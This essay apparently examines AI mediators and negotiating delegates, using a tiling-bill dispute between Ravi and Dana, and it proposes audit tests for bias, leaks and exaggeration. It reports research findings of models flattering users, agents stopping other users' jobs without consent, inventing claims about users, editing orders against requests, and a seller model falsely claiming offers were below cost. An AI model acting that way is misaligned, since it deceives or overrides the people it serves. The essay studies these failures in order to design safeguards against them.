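A delegate can flatter its own principal as easily as it can give in to the counterparty. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a conflict from their own lives, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

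These participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. So a company can't detect the problem from customer satisfaction, and may make it worse by training its models on users' ratings.

For Ravi and Dana, things can go wrong at the first step, before the delegates exchange any offers. If Dana's assistant keeps agreeing that the tiling is a disgrace, she may decide that a court would cut the bill drastically, and so lower her limit from £7,500 to £5,300. Ravi's minimum is £5,500, so no price suits them both. Her delegate may then negotiate loyally and skilfully but still find no deal, and she and Ravi lose the £2,000 joint gain. No test of the delegate's loyalty would catch this, because the delegate followed her instructions exactly.

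A better intake would have the AI set out Ravi's strongest arguments and ask Dana what she would expect to pay if a judge believed him on each point, before asking for her limit. A separate instance could also estimate the likely result from a neutral description of the dispute that doesn't say which party is asking. The estimate may still be wrong, but the model can't tailor it to the party asking. Dana should set her limit after reading the estimate, since people find it hard to give up a figure they have already announced.

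### Representatives with a reputation to protect

The objections to separate delegates so far are that they hide facts, use whatever advantage they have and aren't accountable to anyone for the agreement as a whole. Lawyers face the same complaint, but the legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that representatives can also allow people who don't trust each other to cooperate.

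The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if both cooperate. Ravi and Dana face a similar choice when deciding whether to share their photographs, time sheets and messages. If both share, they settle quickly and each gains £1,000. If both conceal, the dispute drags on and each gains £600. If only one conceals, that person gains £1,400 and the other £300. Each gains more by concealing whatever the other does, so two strangers who expect to deal with each other only once will both conceal.

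A lawyer expects to handle many more disputes. One known for fair dealing attracts clients who want a cheap, quick settlement, and would lose that business by hiding documents to win one client an extra £400. Ravi can therefore commit himself to cooperating by hiring such a lawyer and telling Dana whom he has hired. If she responds by hiring a lawyer known for fighting everything, he can switch to one like hers before disclosing anything. If she also picks a cooperative lawyer, each has reason to trust the other's lawyer, even though they don't trust each other.

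Relying on cooperative lawyers works only if people can tell which lawyers are cooperative, and if those lawyers refuse to cheat when a client asks them to. Gilson and Mnookin recognised that this can fail. Lawyers paid by the hour may profit from a longer fight, and an honest mistake can look like a betrayal.

AI delegates meet some of the argument's conditions. One model handles far more disputes than any lawyer, so its conduct in each could affect its reputation in all of them, and transcripts make that conduct easier to check. In Project Deal, users' requests for aggressive bargaining had little measurable effect on prices, which suggests that how a model bargains may depend more on its training than on its client. A supplier could publish what its delegate will refuse to do, such as lie about documents or invent a rival offer, and let outsiders test whether it does refuse.

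However, Dana usually can't verify which model is writing to her or what instructions Ravi gave it. He could tell her that he uses a delegate known for honesty but use another one. The supplier may also change the model, as Anthropic did when it dropped the training that had made Opus 4.7 harder to exploit. A lawyer who cheats risks losing clients and a licence. A delegate has neither to lose, and its supplier may lose very little if one tiling dispute goes badly.

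A mediation platform could fill part of this gap by running both delegates, confirming to each party which model and version the other is using, and applying the same public rules of conduct to both without revealing either brief. Ravi and Dana could agree on those rules, including which records both sides must share, before choosing their delegates. The delegates could still keep each party's limits private and bargain hard over the price, but neither could gain £400 by hiding the time sheets.

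## Comparing one shared agent with separate agents, and combining them

Experiments on delegates and experiments on shared mediators usually use different tasks, models and participants. If mediators do better in one study than delegates do in another, the mediators may have had easier disputes. A few studies have tested both arrangements on the same cases. Nearly all of these studies used simulated users, so they are better evidence of how AI agents coordinate than of how people settle disputes.

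### One agent for everyone or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. In one arrangement, a coordinator received every user's request and acted for all of them. In the other two, each user had a separate agent. Agents on a communicating team could message each other, while agents on a silent team could not. The scenarios came from four settings:

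- Between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run AI jobs overnight on one shared budget. In one scenario, the jobs needed nearly three times the budget.
- Four programmers each wanted a fix in a software release before a deadline, but they shared one or two test machines.
- Urgent patients rang a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent had to move a routine patient and find that person another appointment.
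- Groups of 4 to 16 people shared a food order or a travel booking. One of them made a specific request, such as having only a side dish so that the others could spend more.

These are the results for the two Claude models, with teams that could communicate:

| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
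| Shared budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Value of released fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Group orders | Runs that honoured the request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Silent teams did very badly in two of the settings. On the shared budget, they reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, and in group orders they rarely honoured the request. At the clinic, however, Opus 5's silent teams did better than its communicating ones (81.0% against 69.5% on the runs that both completed). Agents there could read each other's notes on patients' records, so they had less need to send messages.

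In half of the clinic scenarios, each patient explained everything in one call, while in the other half the facts were scattered across calls. For example, one man rang only to move next week's blood test. His daughter, ringing another agent about her inhaler, mentioned that he had just started an antibiotic, which meant he needed the test that day. GPT-5.6-sol's teams nearly matched its coordinator when the calls were complete (92.8% against 96.8%) but fell far behind when the facts were scattered (56.9% against 92.6%). Two of the other four models showed a similar pattern. Delegates face the same difficulty with early tiling, because each knows only one half of the trade.

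### How the teams failed

On teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action on the shared budget, compared with 10% on teams of sixteen. Larger teams also tended to waste more of the budget on jobs that never finished. A dispute between two people needs only two delegates, but the delegates can still stall if each waits for the other to make the first offer.

Other agents interfered too readily. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a designer who looked only at the group's total might choose a model that overrides individual users' interests. In group orders, 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, included at least one edit that went against the request, such as removing the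 dish someone had asked for.

An AI judge also found that the agents made claims about a person that they had no basis for in 58% of Opus 5's runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's. Paliskara and colleagues did not check the judge against human ratings, and they did not establish that these claims or the unwanted edits caused the poor results.

There is better evidence about agents that placed an order too early. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the confirming agent, but that agent had seen it before confirming in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Agents that had seen the request honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that had not. The same thing could happen to Dana if her delegate accepts a February date before seeing her message that she can't pay until March.

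To test remedies, Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong. With no changes, Opus 5's teams honoured the request in 45.5% of the reruns, so luck explained many of the original failures. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%. Restricting the final step to one lead agent hardly helped (47.4%). Written house rules helped less than the software check, raising Opus 5's success from 44% to 58% in new runs. The rules required agents to get permission before changing someone else's items, but agents still made more than 90% of such edits before that person's agent had sent any message.

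An application for Ravi and Dana should therefore refuse a delegate's acceptance while that delegate has unread messages, and cancel earlier acceptances whenever the text changes.

### How much better instructions helped

At the clinic, the teams often had the information they needed but did not act on it. In the scenarios with scattered facts, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts for 80% of the urgent patients that Opus 5's teams missed. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

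Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering an alternative, to act on what other callers said about a patient, and to make the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5's teams and 91.8% for Sonnet 5's, well above the rates for their coordinators.

The coordinators did not receive these instructions, though, and might also have improved with them. The original comparison was biased toward the coordinators, because the researchers had screened the scenarios to make sure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. Neither the 14-point deficit of Opus 5's teams before the instructions nor their 11-point lead afterwards isolates the effect of using separate agents.

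In the software releases, the coordinator was better at prioritizing fixes. When it released two, it put the more valuable one first at least 97% of the time, compared with between 19% and 49% for the teams. In the hardest scenario, telling every Opus 5 agent the release manager's order of priority raised the result from 65% to 97%. Sonnet 5's agents improved only from 55% to 67%, until the researchers also told them to drop the last fix on the list, which brought them to 95%. The same addition lowered Opus 5's result to 83%. These tests had about five runs per scenario, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that an instruction that helps one model can hurt another.

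Ravi and Dana have no release manager. At a clinic, everyone can accept that the sicker patient goes first, but a builder and his client disagree about the priorities themselves. Better instructions can get their delegates to read messages and bring up early tiling, but they can't settle who should get the £1,100 it adds.

### A mediator's proposal against direct bargaining

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, compared agents that bargained for themselves with agents that received a proposal from a mediator. The agents swapped goods and had no money. Suppose A has three bags of sand and one of cement, while B has one of sand and three of cement. A values each bag of sand at 5 and each bag of cement at 95. B values them at 55 and 45. These numbers follow the study's rules for building a market, and they allow the following trades, among others:

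| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives three sand for three cement | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| A gives three sand for one cement | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The first trade produces the largest joint gain, but B prefers the second. If B knows only that A likes cement better than sand, it can't tell whether A would still gain from the second trade. Once B knows A's exact values, it can see that A would, and may hold out for that trade.

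The comparison covered 30 markets in which, as here, B had more opportunity to do this. In direct bargaining, two instances of the same model exchanged up to eight messages, each trying to maximise its own gain. In the mediated version, a third instance, told to maximise the joint gain, proposed a trade, and the two agents privately accepted or refused it. The researchers tried three levels of information, in which each bargaining agent knew only its own values, also knew the other agent's order of preference, or knew everyone's exact values. The mediator received the values that each level allowed.

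All four models in this comparison bargained better when they were given only the other side's order of preference than when they were given its exact values. The mediator did best with exact values, coming close to the largest possible joint gain, but with less information it did worse than direct bargaining.

When GPT-6 Sol agents bargained directly in markets where B had more opportunity to push, exact values raised B's gain by 11.1% of the largest possible joint gain and lowered A's by 22.5%. But the effect was different for some models. For Claude Sonnet 5, exact values raised the joint gain from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum across all 90 of the study's two-good markets.

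Erdogan and colleagues caution that the mediated version changed the goal, the instructions and how the agents communicated, as well as who received the information. The bargaining agents could ask questions, but the mediator had only the information it was given. In a separate test on six markets, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's result by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything. A mediator that interviewed both sides first might therefore overcome much of its disadvantage.

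The mediator would have a harder job with Ravi and Dana, because the researchers gave it the true values, whereas a mediator usually has to get them from parties with a reason to lie. Its near-perfect result with full information is best read as what a mediator could achieve if both sides were honest. Maximising the joint gain also does not ensure a fair split. In the example, this mediator would propose the first trade, which gives A nine-tenths of the gain. An agent in B's position may accept 30 because it is better than nothing, but a person might refuse out of anger.

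Another of the study's experiments is closer to the dispute over the bill, although it had no mediator. A seller with a minimum price c and a buyer with a maximum price v bargained over one item, and the researchers scored the balance of the agreed price p with a rescaled Nash product:

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

An even split scores 1, and a price at either side's limit scores 0. With four messages, GPT-5.1 agents reached agreement 70% of the time when told only that a deal was possible, and 93.3% of the time when told both limits. But the average score of their agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A 70–30 split scores 0.84, and a split of roughly 94–6 scores 0.24. Telling the delegates both limits could therefore make a deal between Ravi and Dana more likely, but also much more lopsided.

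Keeping the limits secret also has a drawback, because it lets agents bluff. In one conversation, a Sonnet 5 seller had a minimum of 22.4 and the buyer could pay up to 26.6. The buyer offered 25 and then 26. Each time, the seller falsely replied that the offer was below its cost, and the talks ended with no deal, although one would have helped both sides.

### Privacy and who bears the cost

Delegates can also protect the wrong facts. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents scheduled five meetings, each for three of their users. Each agent could see only its own user's calendar. In the harder version, moving an existing commitment carried a penalty of 1 to 3 points, depending on how disruptive the move was.

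The study did not test a language model as a coordinator, but it compared its language models with fixed procedures. In one procedure, each agent sends the meeting's organiser its costs for every time slot, and the organiser picks the slot with the lowest total. This procedure scheduled every meeting, while one that protected privacy as far as possible scheduled only 49%. The language models scheduled between 77% and 84%.

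To measure what an agent gave away, Zou and colleagues assumed that the others began with a 50% belief that each slot was taken, and added up

|belief afterwards − 0.5|

over all the slots. Becoming certain about one slot therefore adds half a point. For the language models, the researchers asked each agent how its beliefs had changed and counted only the changes in the right direction. They regard the result as a lower limit on the leakage.

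GPT-5.4 Mini gave away less than most models (4.6 points), but its users had the most unnecessary disruption, at 1.49 points compared with 0.24 to 0.59 for the others. That disruption was also divided the most unevenly. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own burdens or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so the other agents had little reason to spare its user. Llama 4 Maverick gave away even less (3.5 points), but its users had the least unnecessary disruption.

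GPT-5.4 Mini may have been following its instructions too strictly. Agents had to describe difficulties only in words and could not share their cost figures. A good delegate has to do something similar for Dana, keeping her bank balance private while still saying that paying in February would be hard. Zou and colleagues assumed honest reporting, so their results don't show what happens when a delegate calls every inconvenient date impossible.

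### Shared and private help for real people

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* compared shared and separate agents in an experiment with 138 groups of three people. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates, and each member had some facts that the others lacked. Some groups had one AI facilitator that messaged everybody, some had a private facilitator for each member, and the rest had no AI.

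With either kind of facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without AI. There were only 46 groups of each type, so the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points between shared and private facilitators. Groups revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate with the shared facilitator, 1.9 with private facilitators, and 1.7 without AI. The improvement from private facilitators was not significant. Participants found the shared facilitator more usable.

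Everyone in these groups wanted the same result, because members earned a bonus only if all three chose the right candidate. A facilitator that encourages openness helps in that situation. In a dispute, it might encourage Dana to reveal how badly she wants the tiling finished before Ravi has named a price.

### How far the results apply to disputes

The coordinator in *Worse Together* could make decisions, but a mediator can only propose them. With a shared budget, the best overall plan may leave some users' jobs undone. If a mediator proposed an equivalent plan to Ravi and Dana, whoever got the worse deal would refuse it, and the plan would achieve nothing. So the coordinator's 64% doesn't predict how well a mediator would do. A closer test would let any user reject the plan and count the result as zero if someone did.

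The users were also unusually easy to serve. They were simulated, most gave their instructions at the start, and none tried to mislead the coordinator to get more. In one group order, a man with coeliac disease asked his colleagues not to spend the shared budget on expensive gluten-free food for him. People in a dispute seldom make such generous requests. A single agent has a much easier job with honest requests from people on good terms than with two hostile accounts of the same tiling.

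Inaction also became worse as teams grew, from four agents in the smallest to more than fifty in the largest. Two delegates have only one counterpart each to keep track of, so they should coordinate more easily than these teams did, though they have more reason not to coordinate.

The procedural failures are more likely to carry over to disputes, because an agent can overlook an unread message or invent a fact about its user whether or not the users are angry with each other. The agents in the trading experiment were closer to disputants, since they pursued their own interests and could refuse a proposal. Even so, the finding that a mediator needs good information is more useful to a designer than the exact size of the mediator's advantage.

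### Delegates who report to a neutral drafter

Ravi and Dana could each brief a delegate in confidence, and the delegates could then report to a neutral AI that drafts the agreement. Each delegate would check the draft against its brief before Ravi and Dana decided whether to accept it. Ravi and Dana would each keep an agent that works only for them, and the neutral AI would look for trades such as early tiling.

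The combined design is weakest in its reliance on the delegates' reports. A delegate given the drafter's pricing rule can calculate how much to exaggerate, probably better than its principal could. Reports that withhold information are also a problem. Erdogan and colleagues' mediator did worse than direct bargaining when it had little information, so a drafter that receives two guarded reports may produce a worse deal than the delegates would have reached on their own. The service should let the delegates bargain directly if the first draft fails.

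The drafter could also avoid asking for anyone's limit and instead send possible packages to the delegates, who would answer yes or no. But repeated questions can reveal a limit almost as well as asking for it. If the drafter knows only that Dana's limit is between £4,000 and £9,000, each honest answer about a well-chosen price halves the range. Three answers leave a range of £625, and ten leave a range of less than £5. The application should therefore restrict the number of prices the drafter can try, and never show one side the other's answers.

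The drafter could also come in after the delegates have made a deal. Yang and Nyarko tested this order with people who bargained for themselves. Ravi and Dana would keep the first deal if the drafter failed, but the delegates' briefs might be out of date by the time it started work. Yang and Nyarko describe an earlier system that suggested improvements based on what people had wanted before they negotiated. These people's preferences had changed during the talks, and they found the suggestions unattractive. The drafter should therefore interview Ravi and Dana themselves after the first deal, even if their delegates can answer faster.

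### A lead agent above the delegates

Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a lead, an agent with no user of its own that directed the others. In some runs only the lead could change the jobs on the shared budget, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of lead improved the result for teams of every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

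That comparison favoured the lead because it had instructions to spend the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator had instructions only to do its best for everyone. A lead without good instructions could also do harm. In the hardest software release, adding one with no guidance lowered the result from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5.

This design lets every user keep a personal agent while one agent takes responsibility for the whole. But a mistake by the lead affects everyone, and agents with orders to defer to it may stop defending their own users. The lead's instructions to rank by value described giving someone nothing as "a normal, defensible outcome". That may be reasonable for overnight computing jobs, but Dana would reject a settlement on those terms, and a lead with the power to impose one on her would be an arbitrator.

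In a dispute, the lead is safer with authority over procedure only. It could set a deadline, ask both delegates for opening offers at the same time, and make sure they discuss the work as well as the price. A simple program could do much of this, and neither delegate could talk it into an exception. If the lead also proposes terms, it becomes a shared mediator that hears from the parties only through their delegates. That puts Ravi and Dana one step further from the negotiation, which they may dislike if they value control as much as Zhu and colleagues' participants did.

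### Trained stand-ins for the parties

A drafter can also get feedback from models of the parties. The Habermas Machine asks people to criticise its first draft before it writes a second. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to write those criticisms in people's place. Their data came from 2,290 people in the UK, who took part in 1,662 rounds of drafting and criticism, each on a single question. The training maximised the average of

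log π(critique | question, opinion, draft)

where π is the probability that the model gives to what the person really wrote, based on the question, that person's opinion and the draft. The researchers then tested the models on people and questions that had not appeared in the training data.

They argue that a good stand-in doesn't have to use the person's words, as long as it leads to an equally good result for them. So they used another model to predict how much the person would agree with two final statements, one based on the person's real criticism and one based on the stand-in's. Trained stand-ins caused little or no loss in predicted agreement, whether they replaced one member of the group or everyone. Untrained models caused a significant loss.

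Replacing only one person was probably too easy a test of the stand-ins. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the drafter tended to disregard unusual criticisms. If a dissenter's criticism has little effect on the draft, replacing the dissenter with a poor imitation will seem harmless. With only two parties, each criticism should matter much more. The predictions of agreement also came from a model, and nobody asked the participants whether the stand-ins represented them well.

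In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model, acting as the participant's stand-in, praised the draft without mentioning the warning, while the larger one included it. If Dana's stand-in made the smaller model's mistake, it might approve a draft with a February payment date because most people in her position would accept it.

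Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulations and warn against using them to replace people who are accountable for a decision. A mediation service could stay within that limit by using stand-ins to pick the best three of twenty drafts to show Ravi and Dana. Each would still have a separate say in the drafting without having to read every version. But a stand-in that wrongly predicts Dana's preferences could reject the draft she would have liked best without her knowing. The service could reduce this risk by first asking her to rate a few drafts and checking whether the stand-in predicted her ratings. It could also let her read the rejected drafts.

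## Testing an arrangement for bias, leaks and manipulation

If Dana settles at £7,000, she can't tell whether she would have paid £6,600 had she written first, or whether the AI revealed something she said in private. She has no other settlement to compare it with. Someone buying or auditing the system can run invented disputes through it hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time to see how it affects the terms.

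Before starting, the auditor should write down the number of runs and the result that counts as a failure. Someone who sees the results first can nearly always find a pass mark that the system meets. The supplier should not see the test disputes in advance, because it could adjust the system's instructions to suit them. The tests should use the whole application, since much of the protection is in code outside the model.

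### The swap test

To find out whether speaking first helps, the auditor has the system settle each dispute twice, changing only whether Ravi's or Dana's statement comes first. The auditor sets aside pairs of runs with identical terms. If order makes no difference, about half of the remaining pairs should give Ravi a better price when he goes first. The auditor then repeats the test with the names exchanged, and again with the assertive wording moved from one party to the other. Tone is the hardest to exchange because a rewrite can add or drop a fact, so somebody has to compare the two versions.

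The number of pairs needed to detect a shift from p₀ to p₁ is about

[1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of failing a fair system to about 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. For a shift from 50% to 60%, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.01, or about 194 independent runs. Each run is a pair of mediations, so the test takes 388 mediations. The system fails if going first helps Ravi in 111 or more pairs, or in 83 or fewer. A shift to 70% would take only 47 pairs to detect, and a shift to 55% would take 783.

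The pairs should come from different disputes. Repeating the tiling dispute 194 times would show how the system treats that dispute, but not whether it favours landlords over tenants. If names, order and tone are tested separately, a fair system has about a 14% chance of failing at least one of the three tests by bad luck. Reducing that to 5% takes 259 pairs for each feature.

A pass doesn't rule out bias, because even an exact split of 97 out of 194 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 57% (the 95% confidence interval). A cautious buyer can require the whole interval to fall between 40% and 60%. A perfectly fair system would meet this stricter standard only 57% of the time with 194 pairs, but about 96% of the time with 400 pairs.

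The auditor should also record the amounts, since an advantage in 60% of pairs could be worth £5 or £500. If the price differences within pairs have a standard deviation of £500, the auditor needs about 200 pairs to detect an average advantage of £100.

### The leak test

To test for leaks, the auditor gives Ravi an easily recognised confidential fact, such as a debt of £3,185 to a supplier called Hollis Tiles. Like the scripted counterparties in PrincipalBench, whoever plays Dana then tries to get the system to reveal it, both early and late in the conversation. Afterwards the auditor searches for the fact in everything that reached Dana's side, including drafts, summaries, notifications, file names and the edit history of documents.

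A text search will find the name and the number. A second model can look for paraphrases, such as a remark that Ravi's cash is tight. The auditor should also plant some leaks to see how many the search catches.

A system that shows no leaks in 300 test runs may still leak. If p is the true leak rate, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. At that rate, a service handling 10,000 disputes a year would leak in about 100 of them. If the search misses a fifth of leaks, a true rate of about 1.25% would have the same 5% chance of going undetected. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% at the same 5% threshold takes about 3,000 runs with no leaks, which is worth doing if the secrets include a home address or a diagnosis.

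Searching can't detect what Dana could infer from the terms. To measure that, the auditor runs each dispute twice, with Ravi's limit at £5,500 and then at £6,500, and picks one version at random. A person or model sees everything Dana received in that version and guesses which limit Ravi had. About 194 guesses are enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from chance. Any proposal that depends on both limits will reveal something about them, so the pass mark has to be looser for limits than for facts that should not affect the terms, such as Ravi's health, where the guesser should do no better than chance.

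### The exaggeration test

Because the auditor invented the disputes, the auditor knows each party's true limits and can measure what a party gains by lying. To test this, the auditor changes one party's report, keeps the other's honest, and records whether the parties agree and on what terms.

Suppose the system proposes the midpoint and Ravi's true minimum is £5,500. The auditor tests him against four versions of Dana, whose limits are £6,000, £7,000, £8,000 and £9,000. A dispute that doesn't settle counts as a gain of zero.

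| Minimum Ravi reports | Disputes settled | Ravi's average gain | Dana's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,500 (true) | 4 of 4 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| £6,500 | 3 of 4 | £1,313 | £563 |
| £7,500 | 2 of 4 | £1,250 | £250 |
| £8,500 | 1 of 4 | £813 | £63 |

Ravi's best lie gains him about £310, costs Dana about £440, and prevents one dispute in four from settling. If the auditor tested only against the version of Dana who can pay £9,000, every lie in the table would gain Ravi money at her expense, and none would prevent a settlement.

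A practical way to test an AI drafter is to compare it, on the same disputes, with a simple program that proposes the midpoint between the parties' reported figures. The drafter fails if a party's best lie gains more than it would with the program, or prevents more agreements. The test can't require that lying gain nothing, because no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can remove every reason to lie and still complete every worthwhile deal. Detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs with the honest report and 200 with the false one.

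People exaggerate other things besides prices, so the auditor should also test the arrangement with an invented deadline, an overstated defect and a rival offer that doesn't exist. A drafter that asks for photographs may do much better on these tests than one that accepts each statement as true.

### The unequal-delegate test

The auditor gives Ravi the stronger of two models and Dana the weaker, then swaps the models without changing either brief. Suppose the average price is £7,100 when Ravi has the stronger model and £6,300 when Dana has it. The £800 gap comes from the models and equals 40% of the £2,000 joint gain. The two prices average £6,700, which is £200 above the balanced price. That suggests Ravi also has an advantage from his position, perhaps because his side names the first figure. Pairing each model with itself helps to check this.

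A buyer might set the pass mark at 10% of the joint gain, or £200. With the same £500 standard deviation as before, about 50 exchanged pairs would be enough to detect a gap of that size. The test should use the models customers will have, such as the free and paid versions of the service. If the gap is too large, the simplest remedy is to give both parties the stronger model.

### Where to start

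An auditor with a limited budget can begin with the test aimed at each arrangement's main weakness.

| Arrangement | Test to run first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared conversation | Swap | One model reads both parties' words, and they have few secrets from each other to leak |
| Private caucuses | Leak | The system holds confidential facts from both sides |
| Separate input collection | Exaggeration | The draft depends on statements that the other party never sees |
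| One delegate per party | Unequal-delegate, then leak | The price depends on bargaining skill, and a leaked limit can cost most of a party's gain |

A combined design, in which delegates report to a neutral drafter, needs the leak and exaggeration tests as well as the unequal-delegate test. The test results are no longer valid once the supplier changes the model, so the purchase contract should require notice of changes and retesting.

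### Following up real disputes

Tests with simulated disputants can show which terms a system produces, but not whether Dana will pay in March, whether Ravi will come back to finish the tiles, or whether either of them will later feel cheated.

One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. Wissler (2018), in *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*, summarises a review of 47 studies of what human mediators do. Pressing or directing the parties increased settlement or related outcomes in 11 of 30 results, reduced them in 5 and had no effect in 14. Of the 13 results on the parties' relationships and their views of the mediation, 1 was positive and 6 were negative. Asking the parties for their own suggestions had no reported negative effects on either kind of outcome, though few studies had examined it. The review gave weak and strong studies equal weight,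 and all the mediations took place in person, so its figures can't predict how people will react to an AI. But like the Maryland small-claims study, they show why a settlement rate alone is not enough to test an arrangement.

An operator should therefore measure at least three things after real disputes:

- **Satisfaction**, from each party separately, at signing and again about three months later. The questions should cover pressure and whether the party understood whom the AI worked for.
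- **Compliance**, meaning whether each party paid or did the work on time, with evidence such as a bank record or a photograph.
- **Return to court**, from court records after a year where possible, including new claims about the same work.

Satisfaction should be measured alongside the other two, because people tend to like an AI that flatters them. The follow-up also has to include people who gave up or refused the terms, because they may have the most to complain about. Operators should get each party's permission at intake to contact them later.

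Ideally, the operator would assign willing parties at random to different arrangements, so that harder disputes don't all end up in one of them. Detecting a change in a rare outcome requires many disputes. For example, detecting a rise in returns to court from 10% to 15% takes about 690 disputes in each group, more than most pilot projects will have. Smaller services could pool their results if they used the same questions.

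Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, treat the views of laypeople and professionals as important evidence of whether the use of AI in dispute resolution is legitimate. This is another reason to ask real people, since a simulated Dana's opinion does not count as such evidence.

### What a neutral owes and what a representative owes

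Professional rules already separate the two jobs. They were written for people, so they generally don't bind a language model or the company that sells it. But a human mediator who uses an AI still has to follow them, and a buyer can write them into a contract.

The American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution (2005) approved the current US Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, but their force varies. The Idaho State Bar adopted them as aspirational in *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), so breaking one is not in itself grounds for discipline by the bar, but the New York State Unified Court System's *Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2026) apply to all mediators in the state's trial court-connected programmes.

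The Model Standards require a mediator to be impartial and to withdraw if that becomes impossible. An operator that applied this rule to a shared AI mediator would suspend the AI after a failed swap test and pass open cases to a person. The Standards also forbid mediators to seek higher settlement rates or fees by undermining the parties' freedom to decide. An operator that tunes its mediator to maximise settlements, and measures nothing else, risks undermining that freedom.

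The Standards prohibit a mediator from passing on what a party said in a private caucus, directly or indirectly, without that party's consent. Indirect disclosure is hard to avoid when an AI drafts the terms. If Dana can calculate Ravi's limit from a midpoint proposal, the mediator has arguably disclosed it. The operator should therefore explain to Ravi what Dana could work out and get his consent before the mediator uses the figure that way.

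Dana's delegate has none of these duties towards Ravi, and it may use anything his side reveals.

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 2.4*, a lawyer acts as a neutral when helping two or more people who are not the lawyer's clients to resolve a matter between them. The lawyer must tell anyone without a lawyer that a neutral does not represent them, and must explain how a neutral differs from a representative if they seem not to understand. A comment in the Massachusetts version, *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 2.4*, says the potential for confusion is significant when parties have no representatives. Most people who use an AI for a £10,000 dispute will not have a representative. If Dana asks a shared mediator how to get Ravi down to £6,000, she has probably mistaken it for her adviser, and it should explain its role before going on.

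The two roles also have different standards of honesty. According to a comment in *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 2.4*, Rule 4.1 governs what a representative tells the neutral and the other parties, except before a tribunal, where a stricter rule applies. Rule 4.1 forbids false statements of material fact, but lawyers have traditionally been allowed some bluffing about what their client would accept. By that standard, Dana's delegate could say that £6,500 is as high as she wants to go, but could not invent a surveyor's report. A mediator may not bluff this way, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, because parties rely on a neutral for a frank assessment. An AI mediator that knows Dana would pay £7,500 must not tell Ravi that she will never go above £6,500.

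A lawyer who has mediated a dispute also generally can't represent one of the parties afterwards unless everyone consents in writing. The software equivalent is to stop a delegate from loading the memory of an earlier mediation. Otherwise, if the talks fail and Dana uses a delegate from the same service, that delegate might start with everything Ravi said in caucus.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, good data practices and human oversight. One high-risk category covers AI that helps a court to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court). The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* concern courts. They classify a system that drafts small-claims decisions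 as high-risk, but not one that only transcribes hearings.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system used outside court falls into this high-risk category only if it is for use by a dispute resolution body and the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Arbitration normally qualifies. Mediation counts as alternative dispute resolution, but a system is not high-risk under this category if the result is only a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. That can change if the parties have a court make their agreement enforceable, or if the outcome binds just one side, such as the trader. The boundary is not always clear, because a signed settlement is often an enforceable contract even without a court's approval. A firm that offers mediation in the EU should check the national law.

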